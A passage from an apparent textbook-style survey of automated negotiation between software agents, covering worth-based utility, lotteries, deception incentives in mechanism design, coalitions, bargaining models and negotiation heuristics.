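The compromise encounter fails the sum condition because the joint plan takes 8 units of work, more than the 2 + 2 the agents would need alone. If agents judged a deal against the work they would do alone, as postmen do, they would refuse every plan that satisfies both and achieve nothing. That seems too strict, since an agent that could have reached its goal alone with 2 units of work may still be willing to do 5 when another agent is present.

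Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore changed the definition of utility. They defined the *worth* of a goal as the highest expected cost an agent would accept to reach it, and the agent's utility from a deal as that worth minus the agent's expected cost. The theorem about the two conditions still holds with worths in place of stand-alone costs. If the couple with offices on opposite sides of town toss a coin to decide who drives, each drives for 30 minutes on average. They can make a deal if getting to work is worth 35 minutes of driving to each of them, but they are in conflict if it is worth only 25, even though a plan exists that would get both to work.

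The new definition also changes the default outcome when talks break down. An agent now gets zero if the world stays as it is, so the theory assumes that both agents then do nothing. This is a strong assumption when either could act alone. In a household, whoever has the car keys when the argument ends may drive off, so that person has little reason to accept a fair coin toss.

Worth also affects who does the work. Suppose that in the compromise encounter the goal is worth 3 to agent 1 and 6 to agent 2. The total is 9 and the plan costs 8, leaving a surplus of 1, which the mechanism splits equally. Agent 1 takes the lighter role with probability 7/8, so its expected cost is 2.5, while agent 2's is 5.5. Although their positions on the table are identical, agent 2 can expect to do more than twice as much work because it values the goal more, which gives an agent a reason to understate the goal's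 worth.

### Deciding by lottery whose goal to pursue

When no plan can satisfy both agents, they can toss a coin to decide who gets to pursue its goal. If agent 1 wins with probability *p*, the product of their utilities is:

*p*(1 − *p*) × (*w*₁ − *c*₁) × (*w*₂ − *c*₂)

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the two worths. The product is largest when *p* is 1/2, whatever the worths and costs are. Maximizing the product therefore gives both agents an equal chance, even if one has much more to gain. If success would be worth 10 to one agent after costs and 2 to the other, the fair coin gives them 5 and 1 on average, while letting the first agent win outright would produce a total of 10. The first agent could pay the other 5 to give up its goal, and both would do at least as well as under the coin, but the theory does not include payments. The one exception to the fair coin is when the starting state already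 satisfies an agent's goal, because that agent will refuse to deal.

The agents can often do better by working together before they toss. In a *semi-cooperative deal*, they carry out a joint plan that leads to an intermediate state, then toss a weighted coin, and the winner goes on alone to its own goal. If *q* is an agent's chance of winning, its utility is:

*q* × (worth − cost of going on alone) − cost of its role in the joint plan

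In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's example, one agent wants a block moved from slot 2 to slot 3, and the other wants the same block in slot 1. Both also want to reverse a stack of two blocks in slot 4. Each goal is worth 12. Moving the block costs 2. Reversing the stack costs a lone agent 8, because it has to set both blocks down elsewhere before rebuilding the stack. Two agents can each lift one block and put them back in the opposite order, which costs each agent 2.

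If the agents toss a coin at the start, the winner spends 10 to achieve a goal worth 12, so each gains ½ × (12 − 10) = 1 on average. If they make a semi-cooperative deal, reversing the stack together before tossing the coin, each gains ½ × (12 − 2) − 2 = 3 on average. The paper gives 4, but this leaves out the 2 that the loser has already spent. If each goal is worth only 8, neither agent would spend 10 to achieve it alone, but the semi-cooperative deal still gives each an average gain of 1.

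### One protocol for all encounters

Agents may not know in advance which kind of encounter they are in. A *Unified Negotiation Protocol* is any product-maximizing mechanism that lets them propose semi-cooperative deals in every encounter. Agents lose nothing by using it in cooperative encounters, because a plan that satisfies both goals is also a semi-cooperative deal. Its intermediate state is already final for both agents, so the coin toss makes no difference. If each goal is worth at least what it would cost its agent to achieve alone, the agents always have an acceptable deal, since they can toss a coin immediately.

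With this wider choice, agents sometimes prefer to leave one goal unmet even when they could meet both. In the compromise encounter with worths of 3 and 6, satisfying both goals gives each agent ½. If they toss a fair coin at the start instead, agent 1 gets ½ × (3 − 2) = ½ and agent 2 gets ½ × (6 − 2) = 2. A coin weighted slightly toward agent 1 would leave both agents better off than satisfying both goals.

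Zlotkin and Rosenschein built a larger example in which full cooperation benefits both agents, but a coin toss benefits them more. It combines five copies of the compromise encounter with two stacks that both agents want to reverse. Achieving its goal alone would cost each agent 5 × 2 + 2 × 8 = 26, which is also what the goal is worth to it. Together they can fully achieve both goals at an average cost of 24 each, a gain of 2. If they instead cooperate only to reverse the stacks, at a cost of 4 each, and then toss a coin for the rest, each gains ½ × (26 − 10) − 4 = 4 on average.

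Meeting both goals costs 48 and meeting only one costs 18, so the second goal costs an extra 30 but is worth only 26. The agents therefore gain by dropping it, and the coin lets them share that gain. In this example, they would go back to satisfying both goals if each were worth more than 30. *Cooperation and conflict resolution via negotiation* (1991) describes such situations as borderline, but they can arise whenever two goals are much harder to reach together than one at a time.

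A principal might not want its agent to accept a deal in which a coin toss decides whose goal is achieved. The winner gains 12, and the loser spends 4 for nothing. Under the plan that satisfies both agents, the roles can cost 22 and 26, so even the agent with the costlier role achieves its goal and breaks even. The theory assumes that designers build agents to prefer a 51 percent chance of $100 to a certain $50. A company that has promised its customers delivery by noon would probably not want its agent to reason that way, and a committee of such companies might allow deals that leave one agent's goal unmet only when no plan can satisfy everyone.

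### Working for the other agent's goal

In a *multi-plan deal*, the agents agree on two joint plans, one for each agent's goal, and toss a coin to choose between them. Both agents then carry out the chosen plan.

Suppose agent 1 wants to reverse the stack in slot 3 and leave slot 2 unchanged, and agent 2 wants to reverse the stack in slot 2 and leave slot 3 unchanged. Each goal is worth 10 and costs 8 for one agent to achieve alone. The goals contradict each other and have no part in common, so the agents can't usefully cooperate before tossing a coin to decide whose goal to pursue. Under a semi-cooperative deal, the winner then works alone, and each agent's expected gain is ½ × (10 − 8) = 1. Under a multi-plan deal, they reverse the winner's stack together at a cost of 2 each, so the winner gains 8 and the loser loses 2, an average of 3. This is more than the 2 that either would gain if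 the other were absent. Agents with contradictory goals can therefore benefit from each other's presence if working together lowers the cost enough.

A multi-plan deal depends on the loser of the coin toss keeping its word, because the loser has to work for a result it doesn't want when its best move would be to leave. In a semi-cooperative deal, the loser only has to stay out of the way. Multi-plan deals include all the other deals as special cases and offer the largest gains, but committees that can't enforce agreements should probably be more cautious about them than about any of the others. Zlotkin and Rosenschein set aside the question of how agents would find the best deal in such a large set.

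### Agents that clean up after themselves

Some agents can't set a maximum cost for achieving a goal. Their designers may have given them no way to evaluate the goal, or the goal may have to be met whatever the cost. Such an agent still prefers a lower cost, but it can't use the goal's worth as the zero point for measuring utility.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein suggest another starting point. A *tidy* agent cleans up the extra work its presence causes, by offering to do enough of the joint plan that the other agent's share costs no more than acting alone would. In the compromise encounter, the plan costs 8 and acting alone would cost each agent 2, so each offers to bear up to 6. The offers add up to 12, which is 4 more than necessary, and dividing this excess equally leaves each agent with an expected cost of 4.

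In general, if the joint plan costs *T* and a lottery over its roles can produce the split, agent 1 pays:

*c*₁ + (*T* − *c*₁ − *c*₂) / 2

A tidy agent expects to bear its stand-alone cost plus half of the extra work that the two agents cause each other. Two tidy agents can reach a deal whenever some joint plan satisfies both goals, however high its cost. Tidiness doesn't help when the goals contradict each other. It also sets no upper limit on what an agent may have to bear. If the joint plan cost 800, each agent would expect to bear 400. A principal who would give up long before that should state a worth instead.

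### Lying about goals

So far, each agent has known the other's goals. If goals are private, the agents can declare them before they bargain, as the postmen do with their letters. *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1991) examines cooperative, compromise and conflict encounters in a blocks world and finds that an agent can benefit from lying in some of them.

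Zlotkin and Rosenschein's 1996 paper gives a simple example. A black block is in slot 1, a white one is in slot 2 and two gray ones are in slot 3. Agent 1 wants the black block on a gray block in slot 2, and agent 2 wants the white block on a gray block in slot 1. Each agent would need 8 units of effort to reach its goal alone, and each values its goal at 8. Together they can achieve both goals with a total of 8 units, with one agent doing 6 and the other 2. If both are honest, each can expect to do 4 units of work and gain 4.

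Now agent 1 claims that it would accept the black block on *any* block in slot 2. It could apparently do this alone with 2 units of work, by putting the black block on the white one, so it can refuse to do more. The agents then have only one possible deal, in which agent 1 takes the light role and agent 2 the heavy one. But agent 2's goal puts the white block on a gray block in slot 1, which leaves only the other gray block to go under the black one. Agent 1 therefore achieves its real goal and gains 6 instead of 4, while agent 2's gain falls from 4 to 2.

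When goals conflict, an agent can benefit from hiding part of its goal, because the honest agent achieves the hidden part as a side effect of pursuing its own goal. In the postman example, by contrast, a liar must still deliver any letter it hides, because its partner doesn't know about it. Zlotkin and Rosenschein note that hiding part of a goal benefits the liar under pure, mixed, semi-cooperative and multi-plan deals. A lottery over which agent does everything removes most of the beneficial lies in task-oriented domains, but it doesn't prevent this one.

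The liar needs to know something about the other agent. If agent 2 had only wanted slot 1 empty, the plan requiring the least work would have been to put black on top of white, and agent 1 would have had to accept a result it had only pretended to want. A false goal succeeds only if it appears to take less work than the real one and, given what the other agent wants, still leads to a state that satisfies the real one.

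Agents can also gain by lying when their goals contradict each other. Suppose two agents want to reverse different stacks, as in the multi-plan example, but each goal is worth only 8, the same as the cost of achieving it alone. Honest agents toss a fair coin and gain 2 each on average. Agent 1 then pretends that it would also accept another arrangement, which it could reach alone for 6, so its goal seems to be worth 6. A mechanism that maximizes the product of the apparent gains now gives agent 1 a 13/24 chance of winning. Its real average gain rises to 2⅓, as long as the agents still carry out its real goal when it wins. The paper uses a chance of 4/7, which makes the apparent gains equal but doesn't maximize their product. Agent 1 benefits from the lie in both cases. Zlotkin and Rosenschein could not find a mechanism for private goals that makes honesty the best reply.

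### Lying about worth

Often the goals are obvious and only the worth is private. When two robots approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends, each can see that the other wants to cross, but not how long it would be willing to wait. *Negotiation with incomplete information about worth* takes up this case with two sets of rules, strict and tolerant. Under both, the agents begin by declaring their worths at the same moment, and what happens next depends on how the declarations compare with the known costs of acting alone:

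- If both declare at least their stand-alone costs, they bargain as if the declarations were true.
- If only one does, that agent takes charge. It can make the other a take-it-or-leave-it offer, or go ahead with its own goal alone.
- If neither does, the strict rule ends the encounter with no deal, and the tolerant rule lets them bargain anyway.

In the earlier encounter with roles of 6 and 2, each agent would do 8 units of work alone. If each goal is really worth 12, an agent's best declaration is 8. When the other declares 8, declaring 10 raises the agent's expected work from 4 to 5, while declaring 7 lets the other take charge and give it the heavier role. Both agents therefore understate their worth, so the mechanism isn't incentive compatible. Zlotkin and Rosenschein say so in their analysis, though elsewhere in the same paper they say they have an incentive-compatible mechanism for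 private worths. The lie is harmless here because each agent still expects to do 4 units of work, as it would if both told the truth.

The two rules differ in only one of the nine cases that Zlotkin and Rosenschein analyze, a cooperative encounter in which neither agent's goal is worth what it would cost to achieve alone. In that case, as in the earlier example of a shared goal worth 8 that would cost 10 alone, the strict rule is stable but wasteful, while the tolerant rule is efficient but unstable.

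Under the tolerant rule, an agent that is uncertain about the other's worth has reason to tell a smaller lie, but it still has reason to lie. Suppose, in the encounter with roles of 6 and 2, agent 1's goal is worth 6, and it thinks the other will honestly declare either 4 or 6 with equal probability. If agent 1 declares its true worth of 6, it gains 1.5 on average. If it declares 2, it gains either 4 or nothing, an average of 2. If it declares 4, it gets a deal in either case and gains 2.5 on average. A designer with only a rough idea of the other agent would therefore still program its own agent to understate its worth somewhat.

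The strict rule's stability depends on agents never declaring more than their true worth. Zlotkin and Rosenschein ignore such declarations on the grounds that a rational agent wouldn't make them. Yet if agent 1 declares 9 while the other honestly declares 6, agent 1 takes charge. It can then offer a lottery that almost always gives the other agent the heavy role. The other agent gains slightly by accepting, and agent 1 gains nearly 4 instead of nothing. The bluff is dangerous, because if the other agent refuses, agent 1 is supposed to spend 8 on a goal worth 6, but it is hardly irrational. A committee that chose the strict rule for its stability would need some way to hold agents to what they declare.

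Both rules can also fail in compromise encounters. An agent following the recommended strategy there declares its stand-alone cost plus half of the extra work, or its true worth if that is lower. With gray blocks as bases and worths of 3 and 6, agent 1 declares 3 and agent 2 declares 4. The declarations total 7 but the plan costs 8, so the deal fails, although agent 2 could have declared 5 and still gained. Zlotkin and Rosenschein conjecture that permitting semi-cooperative or multi-plan deals would make the strategy stable and efficient, but they don't prove it.

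### Goals that agents can partly meet

In all these examples, a goal that is nearly met is worth nothing. *Compromise in negotiation* (1996) replaces the set of acceptable states with a *worth function*, which gives every final state a value for each agent. In the resulting worth-oriented domain, agents can use multi-plan deals to bargain simultaneously over the plan and how far to satisfy each goal.

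In the Tileworld, agents with conflicting goals can gain more if they accept having only some of their holes filled. Suppose each agent has a large hole worth 8 to it and a small one worth 4, pushing a tile into any hole costs 2, and there are only two tiles. If each agent insists on filling both of its holes, they have to toss a coin for the tiles, and each gains ½ × (12 − 4) = 4 on average. If they settle for less, each fills its large hole and gains 6 for certain. With a third tile, each still fills its large hole and they toss a coin only for the remaining tile, which raises the average gain to 7.

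Graded goals also give an agent more numbers to lie about. With three tiles, suppose agent 1 claims that its large hole is worth 6 instead of 8. It then appears to gain less than agent 2, so the mechanism compensates by always giving it the third tile. Agent 1's real gain rises from 7 to 8, and agent 2's falls to 6. Agent 2 can ask to see a suspicious letter, and a parcel firm can ask for a customer's order, but nobody else can inspect the value agent 1 places on a filled hole, because it exists only in agent 1's program.

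## Changing the rules when the standard assumptions fail

The results on fair division, concessions and lying depend on conditions that a real committee often can't meet. Most of them assume that:

- only two agents negotiate;
- the encounter stands alone, and a long negotiation costs no more than a short one;
- either agent could do any of the work at the same cost;
- no money changes hands;
- someone outside can enforce the deal;
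- every agent has a number for each outcome and cares only about the average;
- working out the costs takes no effort.

Researchers have proposed other rules for encounters in which one of these conditions fails, usually at the price of some guarantee.

### More than two agents

Three or more postmen can also use the all-or-nothing lottery, with one of them delivering everything. Rivka Yagodnick and Rosenschein argue in *Lies in Multiagent Subadditive Task Oriented Domains* that maximizing the product of utilities then divides the saving equally among all the agents. Their own example shows why some agents might object. Agents 1 and 2 have letters for the same two houses, a round trip of 8 units, and agent 3 has a letter for a house in another direction, a round trip of 6. One postman could deliver everything in 14 units, 8 fewer than they would walk separately, so an equal split saves each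 agent 2⅔. But the whole saving comes from the overlap between agents 1 and 2, who would save 4 each if they left agent 3 out.

Sometimes an equal split isn't possible. If agent 3's house were half a unit from the post office, its round would be only 1 unit long, so it couldn't save 2⅔ units. The proof shows that the product of the gains is largest when they are all equal, but not that the agents can reach such a deal. Two agents never have this problem, because their joint saving can't exceed the length of the shorter round.

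Another version of *Lies in Multiagent Subadditive Task Oriented Domains* uses the *Shapley value* instead of an equal split. Each agent gets the amount it adds to the group's saving when it joins, averaged over all the orders in which the agents could join one at a time. In the example, agent 3 never adds anything, and whichever of the other two joins later adds 8, so the shares are 4, 4 and 0.

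In a concave domain, these shares give no subgroup a reason to leave, because an agent adds at least as much saving to a large group as to a smaller one inside it. This fits the main result of *Coalition, Cryptography, and Stability* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1994). Its mechanism for forming coalitions is efficient and leaves nobody worse off in any subadditive domain, but it needs concavity to keep subgroups from breaking away. Parcel firms in an ordinary city therefore can't count on their coalition staying together.

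Ten agents can join a coalition in 3,628,800 different orders. Instead of averaging what each agent adds over all of them, the agents can draw one order at random and give each agent what it adds in that order. Each agent's expected share equals the full average. To prevent anyone from rigging the draw, each agent can publish an encrypted random number and reveal the key only after all the others have published theirs. The combined numbers determine the order.

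Some lies are more attractive in a larger group. Yagodnick and Rosenschein's table for many agents has the same entries as the table for two, including the mistake about hidden tasks. In the fax domain, hiding a shared task from *n* − 1 honest partners benefits the liar whenever its chance of having to make all the calls still exceeds 1/*n*. In the earlier counterexample, agent 1 had faxes for three cities and gained 0.11 by hiding the one for Rome, which agent 2 also had to call. If a third agent joins with the same list as agent 2, the gain rises to 0.15, and each honest agent's expected cost rises from 2 to 2⅔.

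The agents also have to decide which groups to form. Ten agents can divide themselves into groups in 115,975 ways, and twenty agents in about 52 trillion. *Coalition formation* argues that most of the mechanisms from a decade of research are impractical because they need too much computing and assume information that agents don't have. It offers two alternatives, one simple enough for thousands of agents.

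### Concessions to several agents at once

Two agents can easily tell whether an offer is a concession, since the opponent either prefers it to the last one or doesn't. With three agents, an offer can be a concession to one opponent but not the other. For example, if agents 1, 2 and 3 are dividing 12 units and agent 1 changes its proposal from 8, 2 and 2 units respectively to 7, 4 and 1, agent 1 gives up one unit and agent 2 gains two, but agent 3 loses one.

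Endriss found that the main problem in designing a concession protocol for several agents is defining a concession, and he compared several definitions. If a concession has to help every other agent, the talks may stop because no such offer exists. If an agent only has to reduce its own gain, it can do so without helping anyone. An intermediate definition, the *Pareto concession*, requires an agent to help at least one other agent without hurting any of the others. Endriss originally gave an example in which Pareto concessions led to deadlock, but he later found a mistake in it, and his *Errata* leave open whether such deadlock is possible.

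Most researchers now use the *stacked alternating offers protocol*, which doesn't require concessions. The agents take turns, and each either accepts the latest offer or replaces it with another. The negotiation succeeds when all the agents support the same offer. Each agent's strategy determines when it concedes.

*MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) adapts a very simple strategy, Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers (MiCRO), to this protocol. With one opponent, an agent ranks all the deals from best to worst for itself and works down the list. It makes a new offer only if it has made no more distinct offers than its opponent, and otherwise repeats an old one. It accepts any offer that is at least as good for it as the worst deal it is currently willing to propose.

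In the main fax example, agent 1 proposes (4, 0), agent 2 proposes (0, 4), and they continue with (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), which agent 2 accepts. Zeuthen's strategy reaches the same deal, but here neither agent has to know the other's utilities, and each only has to rank the deals for itself, without assigning them numbers.

Because MiCRO counts offers without considering their value, the result can depend on how the committee lists the deals. If the list contained three versions of (4, 0) that differed only in a detail neither agent cared about, agent 1 could propose all three before moving to (3, 1). Agent 2 would meanwhile have made two real concessions, from (0, 4) to (1, 3) and then to (2, 2). It would accept (3, 1), although Nash's product rule would still choose (2, 2).

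With several opponents, a MiCRO agent compares its own count of new offers with that of the opponent who has made the fewest. If it used the highest count instead, two such agents could keep conceding to each other while a stubborn third agent waited for an excellent deal. Under the first version of this rule, one agent could keep accepting another's old offer while a third kept rejecting it, and nobody would make a new one. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues solved this by also treating the acceptance of a new offer as a concession.

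### Delay, deadlines and repeated meetings

Delay is central to the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of bargaining. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum, which loses value each time one of them rejects a proposal.

Suppose the fax agents' saving of 4 shrinks by a tenth after every refusal. An agent that refuses an offer becomes the next proposer, so it will accept nine-tenths of a proposer's share. If *x* is the proposer's share, then 1 − *x* = 0.9*x*, and *x* is about 53 percent. Agent 1 goes first and gets 2.11, agent 2 gets 1.89, and they agree immediately. If the saving shrinks by a fifth for agent 2 and a tenth for agent 1, agent 1 gets 71 percent. Alternating offers favor the more patient company. If both are equally patient and the offers follow each other quickly, the split approaches half each, as in Nash's solution.

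A deadline can give all the bargaining power to the agent that makes the last offer. If both agents know that agent 2 will make it, and the saving doesn't shrink before then, agent 2 can refuse everything until the end and then offer agent 1 almost nothing. Agent 1 would still do slightly better by accepting. The committee could avoid this by choosing the final proposer at random. Each agent would then expect a saving of 2 from waiting and have no reason to accept less beforehand.

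Agents could also try to win by making threats. Agent 2 might announce that it will refuse anything below 3. But if agent 1 offers 2 and refusing would leave agent 2 with less, agent 2 does better to accept. Kraus (2001), in *Automated Negotiation and Decision Making in Multiagent Environments*, points out that a Nash equilibrium can depend on empty threats like this. She therefore requires a perfect equilibrium, which rules them out.

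Kraus applied alternating offers to data centers that had to agree on where to store new data, such as those in NASA's Earth observation system. In each round, one center proposes an allocation and the others simultaneously accept it, reject it or walk out. Any allocation that every center likes at least as much as walking out is the result of some equilibrium, and finding all of these allocations takes too much computing. So each center first proposes an allocation, and together they select the one that does best on an agreed measure, such as the total benefit. They then use equilibrium strategies that lead to that allocation in the first round. The centers did better with this method than under NASA's fixed policy of assigning data by topic.

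Kraus also worked with Jonathan Wilkenfeld and Zlotkin on agents that delay affects differently. One agent may lose by waiting for a shared machine while another gains by continuing to use it. According to Zlotkin and Rosenschein, the agents' attitudes to time affect which deal they make, but they can still make it without delay.

Agents that meet every day can also punish each other. In the two-agent counterexample, agent 1 gains a ninth of a unit each morning by hiding its fax for Rome. Agent 2 could threaten to end the arrangement if it found out, but agent 1 may not believe the threat, because agent 2 still saves 2 every morning despite the lie. A smaller punishment, such as insisting that agent 1 make all the calls the next morning, is more credible. Agent 1 would lose its usual saving of 3 but be no worse off than if it worked alone, and agent 2 would willingly carry out the punishment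 because it would pay nothing that day.

### Unequal costs

The lottery works because a call costs the same whichever agent makes it. Suppose instead that calling London costs 4 for agent 1 and 2 for agent 2, while calling Rome costs 2 for agent 1 and 4 for agent 2. Both agents have faxes for both cities, so each would pay 6 alone. An all-or-nothing deal, in which one agent makes both calls, saves 6 in total, but they would save 8 if each agent called the city that is cheaper for it.

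The *contract net*, an early protocol by Reid Smith, lets agents find such divisions by bidding. An agent announces a task, the others bid for it, and the winner may pass parts of it on to others the same way. Smith designed the protocol for programs that solve a problem together, so he had no reason to worry about dishonest bids. Rival companies with private costs would have to worry about them. If agent 1 pays agent 2 to call London, agent 1 is effectively a buyer that values the call at 4 and agent 2 is a seller with a cost of 2, so each has a reason to misstate its figure.

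### Paying for honesty

Agents that can pay each other can use the Clarke tax, which Ephrati and Rosenschein proposed as an alternative to bargaining. Each agent declares what every option is worth to it, and the option with the largest total wins. An agent whose declaration changes the result pays a tax equal to the loss it causes the others.

Suppose three agents must choose between plans A and B. Plan A is worth 5 to agent 1 and nothing to the others. Plan B is worth 3 to agent 2, 1 to agent 3 and nothing to agent 1. Plan A wins by 5 to 4. Without agent 1, the others would have chosen plan B and gained 4, so agent 1 pays 4. Agent 1 can't do better by overstating or understating plan A's value, because its declaration affects whether plan A wins but not how much agent 1 pays if it does, as in a second-price auction.

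The tax can't go to agents 2 and 3, because agent 2 could then raise both agent 1's tax and its own refund by claiming that plan B was worth 3.9. But if the tax of 4 leaves the group, the three agents end up with a total of 1, whereas plan B would have given them 4. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call the lost payments the "price of stability". The committee could reduce the waste by giving the money to someone useful who has no vote, such as the operator of the network.

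Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that something has to give even in the simplest kind of trade. Their theorem is about one seller with one item and one buyer. Each knows only its own value for the item and cares only about its average profit. The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere within a known range. The ranges overlap, so the two sides can't be certain that a trade is worthwhile. No procedure can then meet all of these conditions in equilibrium:

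- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody else has to subsidize the trade.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem can cover every possible bargaining procedure because of the *revelation principle*, which Zlotkin and Rosenschein also describe. We can add to any procedure, however complicated, a program that asks each agent for its true value and then plays the agent's equilibrium strategy for it. No agent has a reason to lie to this program. A procedure in which agents honestly declare their values can therefore achieve whatever a more complicated one can, so Myerson and Satterthwaite only had to consider procedures of this kind.

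The difficulty is that giving both sides a reason to be honest costs money. A buyer has no reason to understate its value if it pays only the seller's cost, and a seller has no reason to overstate its cost if it receives the buyer's full value. But if the cost is $4 and the value is $6, the buyer pays $4 and the seller receives $6, so someone else has to supply the other $2. The theorem shows that less demanding ways of encouraging honesty don't solve the problem either.

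For example, an hour of computing time might have a cost to the seller and a value to the buyer that each fall between $0 and $12, with all amounts equally likely. Each names a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, the seller asks for $3 plus two-thirds of its cost, and the buyer offers $1 plus two-thirds of its value. With a cost of $4 and a value of $6, the seller asks for $5.67 and the buyer offers $5, so they miss a gain of $2. They trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least $3. Their joint gain averages $1.69, compared with $2 if they made every worthwhile trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure without a subsidy achieves a higher average in this case.

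The theorem doesn't apply if both sides know that a trade is worthwhile. If the cost is always below $5 and the value always above $7, the committee can fix the price at $6, and neither side gains by lying. The telephone auction avoids the problem because the customer will make the call anyway. The theorem also assumes that agents can pay each other, so it doesn't directly explain why Zlotkin and Rosenschein found no honest mechanism for private goals. But it suggests that allowing payments might not have been enough.

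### Deals that nobody enforces

In the all-or-nothing deal between the two original fax agents, agent 1 would gain 3 by withdrawing after losing the toss. If the agents can use money, a deposit of more than 3 held by a third party removes this incentive. Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser studied more flexible contracts with levels of commitment, which let an agent withdraw by paying a penalty. Such contracts are useful when a customer may cancel an order after the agents have made their deal.

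Agents can also build up their commitments gradually. Yolum and Singh (2007) warn that committing carelessly is risky, but that agents that are too cautious may never start because each waits for the other. They adapt monotonic concession to this problem. In a simple version, two parcel firms that want to exchange ten deliveries could do them one at a time, so that neither could lose more than one delivery's worth of work, although the firm that goes second could still cheat on the last one.

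### When the calculation is too hard

A postman with 15 addresses has about 650 billion possible rounds. Computer scientists know of no method that quickly finds the shortest round on every map, though good programs can handle thousands of addresses on ordinary maps. Negotiation multiplies the work, because two agents with 30 letters between them can divide the letters in about a billion ways, and every division requires finding the shortest round for each agent. Jennings, Faratin and colleagues (2001), in *Automated Negotiation*, point out that an agent using Zeuthen's strategy may need an exponential number of such calculations for each offer it makes.

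Apart from any effect on honesty, all-or-nothing deals simplify the calculations here because the agents only need to find three rounds: one for each agent's own letters and one for all the letters together. The lengths of those rounds determine the odds of the lottery.

If the agents use a quick approximation instead, the domain may lose the properties on which the theorems depend. A common shortcut is to always drive to the nearest remaining stop. On a straight road with stops 5 and 17 miles east of the depot and 6 miles west of it, the driver goes to the near eastern stop, then the western one, then the far eastern one and home, a total of 56 miles. With another stop 10 miles east, the driver finishes the eastern side before turning back, and the total is only 46. Adding a task has shortened the calculated route, which can't happen in a task-oriented domain. The committee should at least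 require all agents to use the same published program, and let any agent that finds a shorter route submit it.

### Can agents know which equilibrium to play?

Piotr Gmytrasiewicz, who reviewed *Rules of Encounter* in the summer 1995 issue of AI Magazine, later set out a broader case against equilibrium analysis in *On Decision-Theoretic Approach to Game Theory* (2002). An encounter may have many equilibria, and an agent often can't use the theory to predict which one the others will choose. In his example, two defense units, each with three interceptors, face six missiles. Any of the 20 ways to assign three missiles to each unit could be an equilibrium. If the units follow different plans, they may both fire at the same missile and let another through.

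He also objects to the assumption of *common knowledge*. For a fact to be common knowledge, everyone must know it, everyone must know that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Agents can't gain common knowledge by exchanging messages that may get lost. If one agent sends a plan, it needs a confirmation to know that the other received it. The other then needs to know that its confirmation arrived, and every further confirmation needs another in turn.

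In Gmytrasiewicz's approach, each agent predicts what the others will do and then chooses its own best action. The prediction may include what the others know, what they think this agent knows, and the possibility that they aren't rational at all. The nesting stops where the agent has no more information. This usually gives a definite answer, but the agent has to store and update many nested models.

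Zlotkin and Rosenschein have a good answer to the problem of multiple equilibria. The designers meet beforehand and can choose one equilibrium together, so their agents don't have to guess. A published standard also makes common knowledge less of a problem, because the agents don't have to establish the plan through unreliable messages during the encounter.

The reply is weaker when the designers want different equilibria. In the fax agents' game of chicken, each company prefers the equilibrium in which the other's agent always gives way, so the companies have to negotiate over which one to choose. Designers also can't list the equilibria of encounters they can't foresee. The designers of Kraus's data centers had this problem, and could agree beforehand only on a method for choosing an equilibrium when the time came. And a company that joins an open system later may never have heard of the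 agreement.

Gmytrasiewicz's method is therefore most useful where the rules don't specify an agent's action, and he says himself that agents have nothing to deliberate about when a protocol does. If the method replaced the rules, companies would have the same reason to spy on each other as in the pay-what-you-bid telephone auction.

### Heuristics, arguments and tournaments

Jennings and colleagues make a more practical case against relying on game theory. People find it very hard to state consistent preferences, especially when a deal involves price, quality, delivery dates and penalties. An agent working from the wrong preferences will make the wrong deals, however good the protocol is. They also complain that game theory offers many specialized models but no general one, so a small change in the rules can invalidate a result. Even when a best deal is known to exist, an agent may not have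 time to find it.

They recommend *heuristics*, methods that look for a good deal without examining every possibility. One heuristic makes trade-offs between issues. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for delivery in 10 days, and a seller asks for $120 and 14 days. If each day's delay costs the buyer $5, it can propose $80 and 14 days and be no worse off than with its first offer. If each extra day saves the seller $8, the seller gains $12 from the change. The buyer doesn't have to know the seller's figure, since it can guess from the counter-offer that the seller wants more time. Another heuristic adds an issue when the talks are stuck, or removes one that is holding them up.

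*Argument-based negotiation* lets agents give reasons as well as offers. With 10 possible dates and 100 possible prices, there are 1,000 possible deals. A seller that only rejects an offer reveals little about the other deals, but if it explains that it can't deliver before Friday, the buyer can rule out hundreds of them. An agent can also try to change the other's preferences, for example by pointing out a security feature that a car buyer hadn't considered. It can also make promises and threats. But arguments may be false, so the other agent has to judge how credible they are. Jennings and colleagues expect the extra work to limit such agents to a small but important part of the field.

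This argument for heuristics is strong for purchases with many issues, where nobody could write down the cost function that the theory requires. It is much weaker for the fax agents, which can read their costs from a price list. Jennings and colleagues also admit that heuristics often lead to inferior deals, and that designers have to test them extensively because they can't predict how the agents will behave. A committee that chooses heuristics can no longer assure its members that they won't gain by lying.

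Researchers have often done this testing in tournaments. In the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, programs with private preferences negotiate with each other under fixed rules and deadlines, and for years the organizers ranked them by their average utility. From 2015 to 2018, three agents took part in each negotiation. Many of the best entries estimated their opponents' preferences from the offers they received.

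MiCRO does none of this, yet it did better than leading entries from earlier years. It finished only ninth of 19 in 2022 and second of 15 in 2023, but later analysis found that it formed the best equilibrium among the 2022 entries. An agent can get a high average score by exploiting weak opponents, while an equilibrium strategy has to do well against copies of itself. The version for several agents outperformed the winners of 2015, 2017 and 2018. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues also report that it forms an *empirical* equilibrium, which means that no agent gains by switching to another of the strategies they tested. A new strategy could still beat it, whereas the second-price rule's guarantee covers every possible bid.

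MiCRO's designers present it as a measuring tool and don't recommend it for practical use. They concluded that the competition's standard problems may be too simple to show whether sophisticated programs are any better. If so, a committee should be careful about choosing a strategy just because it won a tournament, and should test it on encounters from the committee's own domain.

### Matching the rules to the situation

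| Situation | Possible rule | What the committee gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several agents in a concave domain | Shapley-value shares | No subgroup benefits from leaving | Equal gains for all |
| Several agents with private preferences | Stacked alternating offers with MiCRO | Agents need only a ranking of the deals | Any assurance of the largest product |
| Delay is costly and preferences are known | Alternating offers | Immediate agreement in equilibrium | Equal treatment of patient and impatient agents |
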